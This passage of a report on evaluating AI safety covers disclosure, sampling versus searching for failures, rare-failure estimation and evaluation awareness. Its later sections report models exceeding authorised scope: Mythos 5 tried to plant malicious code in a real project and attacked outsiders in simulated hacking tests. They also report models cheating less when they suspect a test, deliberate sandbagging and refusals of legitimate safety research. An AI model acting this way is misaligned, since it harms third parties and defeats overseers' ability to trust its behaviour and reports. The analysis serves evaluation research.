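There is much less evidence about voluntary measures. The Evaluation Cards audit describes the state of reporting in June 2026, and Reuel and colleagues plan to track reporting over time. Repeating the audit could show whether more developers publish their settings once readers can see which ones are missing. However, an increase in completed fields would be hard to interpret, because better import programs would also fill in more of them.

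### Why developers withhold details

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders often need expert help to interpret them. A full account of how a company tests its safeguards might help somebody get around them. Publishing the test questions would allow later models to be trained on them.

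Developers also have good reasons to test models privately. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and that anonymous testing lets them collect users' opinions without announcing a product early.

But these reasons don't explain most of the omissions. A company could state the temperature, the token limit, the number of runs and the number of variants it tested and reveal very little, because its training methods and test questions would still be secret.

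Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors confidentially examine information that really is sensitive and publish their conclusions. They describe four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

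## Whether safety tests should sample cases or search for failures

Even an auditor with full access to a model has to decide which cases to try. The auditor can run a fixed set of cases and count the failures, or search for failures by using the result of each attempt to choose the next. The choice matters for safety because a failure can be too rare to turn up in a small test and still do serious harm.

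### What safety suites measure

Most safety suites measure one of four things. On each of them, a model can get a reassuring result without being safe or useful:

| What the suite measures | Typical test | How a reassuring result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Requests for help with something harmful | The model refuses nearly everything |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that look harmful | The model complies with nearly everything |
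| Deception and other misconduct | A simulated job in which breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish | The model recognises the test |
| Dangerous capability | A difficult task, such as breaking into a practice network | The model had too little time or poor tools |

Testers can also find a problem they weren't looking for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report no confirmed sabotage by four models, but frequent refusals to help with legitimate safety research.

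### The case for a fixed sample

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a fixed suite for chatbots. MLCommons' *Technical Users* gives its size as more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. They cover twelve kinds of hazard. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the grading. In outline, the test works like this:

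1. The chatbot answers each private prompt, with no further conversation.
2. A group of language models, tuned for the purpose, judges whether each answer breaks a written standard.
3. MLCommons compares the number of violations with the numbers for several reference models, which are among the best openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters. The comparison determines the grade.

Every chatbot gets the same prompts, so the results are comparable, and MLCommons can repeat the test on next year's models. MLCommons keeps half the prompts private, which makes it harder to tune a chatbot to them. With 12,000 prompts, the sampling error is also small. If a chatbot breaks the standard on 1% of them, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points.

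But a grade relative to other models doesn't show how much harm a chatbot will do. A chatbot can beat the reference models and still give too many harmful answers, and better reference models would lower every chatbot's grade. MLCommons also had the prompts written to test particular hazards, so the violation rate isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. The test covers only single answers, so it leaves out harms that develop over a long conversation.

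### What a clean result establishes

If the 12,000 private prompts are spread evenly over the twelve hazards, each hazard has 1,000. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts for one hazard. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

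$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

A perfect result in 1,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower it to one failure in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

The real limit may be worse:

- If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, there are only 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%.
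- If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Grading faults seem to be common in safety suites.
- If people's real requests differ from the test prompts, the calculation gives no limit on failures in use.

One answer per prompt can also miss failures that occur only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. They first took a single answer to each, made up of the model's most likely words, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

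| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This is pass@k with failures in place of successes. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 answers will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. A person who asks once will almost never see a harmful answer, but someone who can keep asking probably will. The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

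### The case for searching

In his 2026 keynote to software testing researchers, Böhme called for "adversarial benchmarking", in which researchers look for the limits of their methods as eagerly as they now collect good results. Software testers already do this, because their job is to find bugs rather than confirm that a program works. He compares a benchmark to a set of tests published with the specification of a communications protocol and expected to find the bugs in every program later written for it.

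Böhme's argument draws on the philosophers David Hume and Karl Popper. Seeing many white swans can't prove that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan proves that they aren't. In the same way, thousands of harmless answers can't prove that a model is always safe, but one harmful answer proves that it isn't.

He also wants a "map of effectiveness" that shows the conditions under which each method works best. He studies fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software many unusual inputs. He and his colleagues found that if the programs in one popular benchmark had been smaller, a fuzzer called LibFuzzer would have beaten all the others. A similar map for a chatbot could show the languages in which it fails to refuse harmful requests.

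Sampling and searching correspond roughly to average-case and worst-case analysis. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that a model fails on input $x$, and $w(x)$ the share of uses in which $x$ comes up. Sampling estimates the average failure rate, while searching looks for the input with the highest chance of failure:

$$\text{average} = \sum_x w(x) f(x), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_x f(x).$$

Suppose a chatbot complies with every harmful request in one language, and one harmful request in 10,000 is in that language. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Someone who tries one harmful request in each of 100 languages, including this one, will find the weakness but won't learn how often it matters in practice.

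The average is more useful for ordinary users, who don't know where the chatbot fails. Attackers look for the weakness and can tell others about it, so requests in that language may become far more common than they were when the tester drew the sample.

A search proves less than worst-case analysis, because a better search might find failures the first one missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that a search can also find failures too rare to ever come up in practice.

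Comparing models by searching for failures is fair only if each model gets the same effort. In a public competition described by NIST, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. If participants spent more time on one model than another, more successes against that model wouldn't show that it was less secure. Testers could report the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within a fixed budget, as data profiles do for solvers.

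MLCommons compromises between sampling cases and searching for failures by using a separate benchmark that applies a set of known attacks to every system. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the drop in the safety score under attack the "Resilience Gap". In version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 systems, and none did better under attack than in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models had "Good" or "Very Good" grades in ordinary use, but every model tested was less safe under attack.

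These results are comparable, but a real attacker would adapt to the model. The score under attack is therefore still an average, but over harder prompts. MLCommons also warns that the grader's error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

When failures are rare, testers have little to count. Böhme and his colleagues had this problem when comparing fuzzers, which they could rank by the number of bugs found or by coverage, meaning how much of a program's code the fuzzer runs. The two rankings can disagree badly. But because bugs are so rare, the coverage ranking on one set of programs often predicted the bug ranking on a second set better than the first set's bug ranking did.

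Jones and colleagues likewise use a measure that varies even when no test fails. For each query, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which may be one in a million. They use the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more queries.

If we write the highest probability as $10^{-k}$, the method assumes that $k$ shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

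| Queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | forecast |

In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all sample sizes tested, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

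Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific sentence, which is easy to calculate but not quite what a developer needs to know. A smaller experiment checked whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for key words, and its forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. The method also relies on the test queries resembling those in real use, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it at the scale of billions of queries.

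Angell and colleagues combine searching with sampling in a technique called importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original would write answer $x_i$ with probability $p(x_i)$ and the copy with probability $q(x_i)$, the estimated failure rate from $k$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

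where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 answers the copy will produce about 50 of them, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original would usually produce none.

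This method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and the experiments used small models. Harmless rewording also changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which prompts to rerun when the number of extra runs is limited. It bases the choice on the results of a few runs per prompt. This can uncover more failures with the same number of runs, but the share of failures among the extra runs doesn't estimate the average failure rate across all prompts, because the testers chose the prompts most likely to fail.

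*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the failure rate for a population in which a given share of users are attackers. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 20% of the time, and one in a million other queries leads to a failure. The overall rate is about 21 failures per million queries, and attackers cause 20 of them. This rate depends mainly on how common attackers are and how often they succeed, and a sample of ordinary queries can't be used to estimate either.

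### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognise a test from its content and behave better than it would in real work, whereas a SAT solver behaves differently in a test only if its author programmed it to.

In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

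To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each had an authorised target, but the model could also attack an outsider. These are the shares of runs in which it tried to deliver such an attack:

| Anthropic models | | OpenAI models | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
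| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

The newer models may be safer. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of the kind seen in Mythos 5 had decreased across its models over time, and suggests that changes in training are responsible. Alternatively, the newer models may be better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. Both changes appeared in the same models, so comparing those models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

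By the earlier arithmetic, a hundred independent runs without an attack would normally put the upper limit on the attack rate at about 3%. If the model suspected a test in 90 of them, only the other 10 show what it does when it suspects nothing, and the limit for that case is 26%. Even the 26% limit assumes that the model always mentions its suspicions.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. A rate of zero can have different causes. When Opus 5.5 held back, its main stated reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

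Safety tests need to observe what a model does, because its answers to questions may not match its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, with added evidence that the maintainer of the software project was a real person. Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm someone when they asked it directly, but it still attacked when they let it continue the task. Questions about right and wrong alone would have missed the problem.

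A controlled experiment can measure part of the effect of recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behaviour. The 34% may be too low if the model already treated the task as a likely test without the added line.

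Developers could run the same comparison on their own suites. Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to adjust the results.

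Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said the test was simulated, since Mythos 5 had also claimed that real people were simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested.

### When a low score is an advantage

An author who enters a solver in a contest wants a high score, so the older rules on tuning are mainly meant to stop authors from tuning too heavily to the test instances. A developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The risk is then weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what the model can do. The closest problem in the older literature is an author who tunes a new program carefully and its rivals badly, except that the developer has a reason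 to neglect its own model.

A developer can elicit a model's capabilities weakly and still report accurate numbers. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of completing each hacking task in a set on one attempt, and the developer's rules require extra safeguards once it completes 50% of the tasks. With six independent attempts per task, the model would complete $1 - 0.88^6$, or 54%, of them. The developer can stay below the threshold by allowing five attempts, which gives 47%, or by reporting only the single-attempt score.

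UK AISI reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A developer could set a low limit to save money, and outsiders couldn't tell this from an attempt to hide a capability.

The incentive doesn't prove that any company has done this on purpose, but Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They want auditors to choose their own measures, disclose financial ties to the companies they audit and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

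Paying testers to find capabilities would restore the usual incentive of a contest. AISI did something like this in 2024, when it offered a bounty for new tests and for software that helps agents do better on them. Paying testers still wouldn't solve sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does worse than it can. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

### Safety scores that follow capability

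A safety score can also improve just because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. A company could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Testers can check for this by holding capability fixed. Suppose two safety tests have a correlation of 0.64 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. Their correlation after removing the effect of capability is

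$$\frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}} = 0.$$

The two tests seem to agree about safety, but capability alone accounts for the agreement.

Later results show that the relationship depends on the test. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. In AISI's simulations, by contrast, some more capable models behaved worse. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the older Opus 4.8, and among the three OpenAI models, each newer one attacked more often than the last. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could overcome practical obstacles that had stopped the weaker ones.

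Greater capability can raise or lower a safety score. A stronger model is better able to carry out an attack, but it may also be better at recognising a test and avoid the attack because of that. If the two effects cancel out, the score will not correlate with capability even though capability affects it. To detect this, testers would have to vary the obstacles to the attack separately from the signs that the model is being tested.
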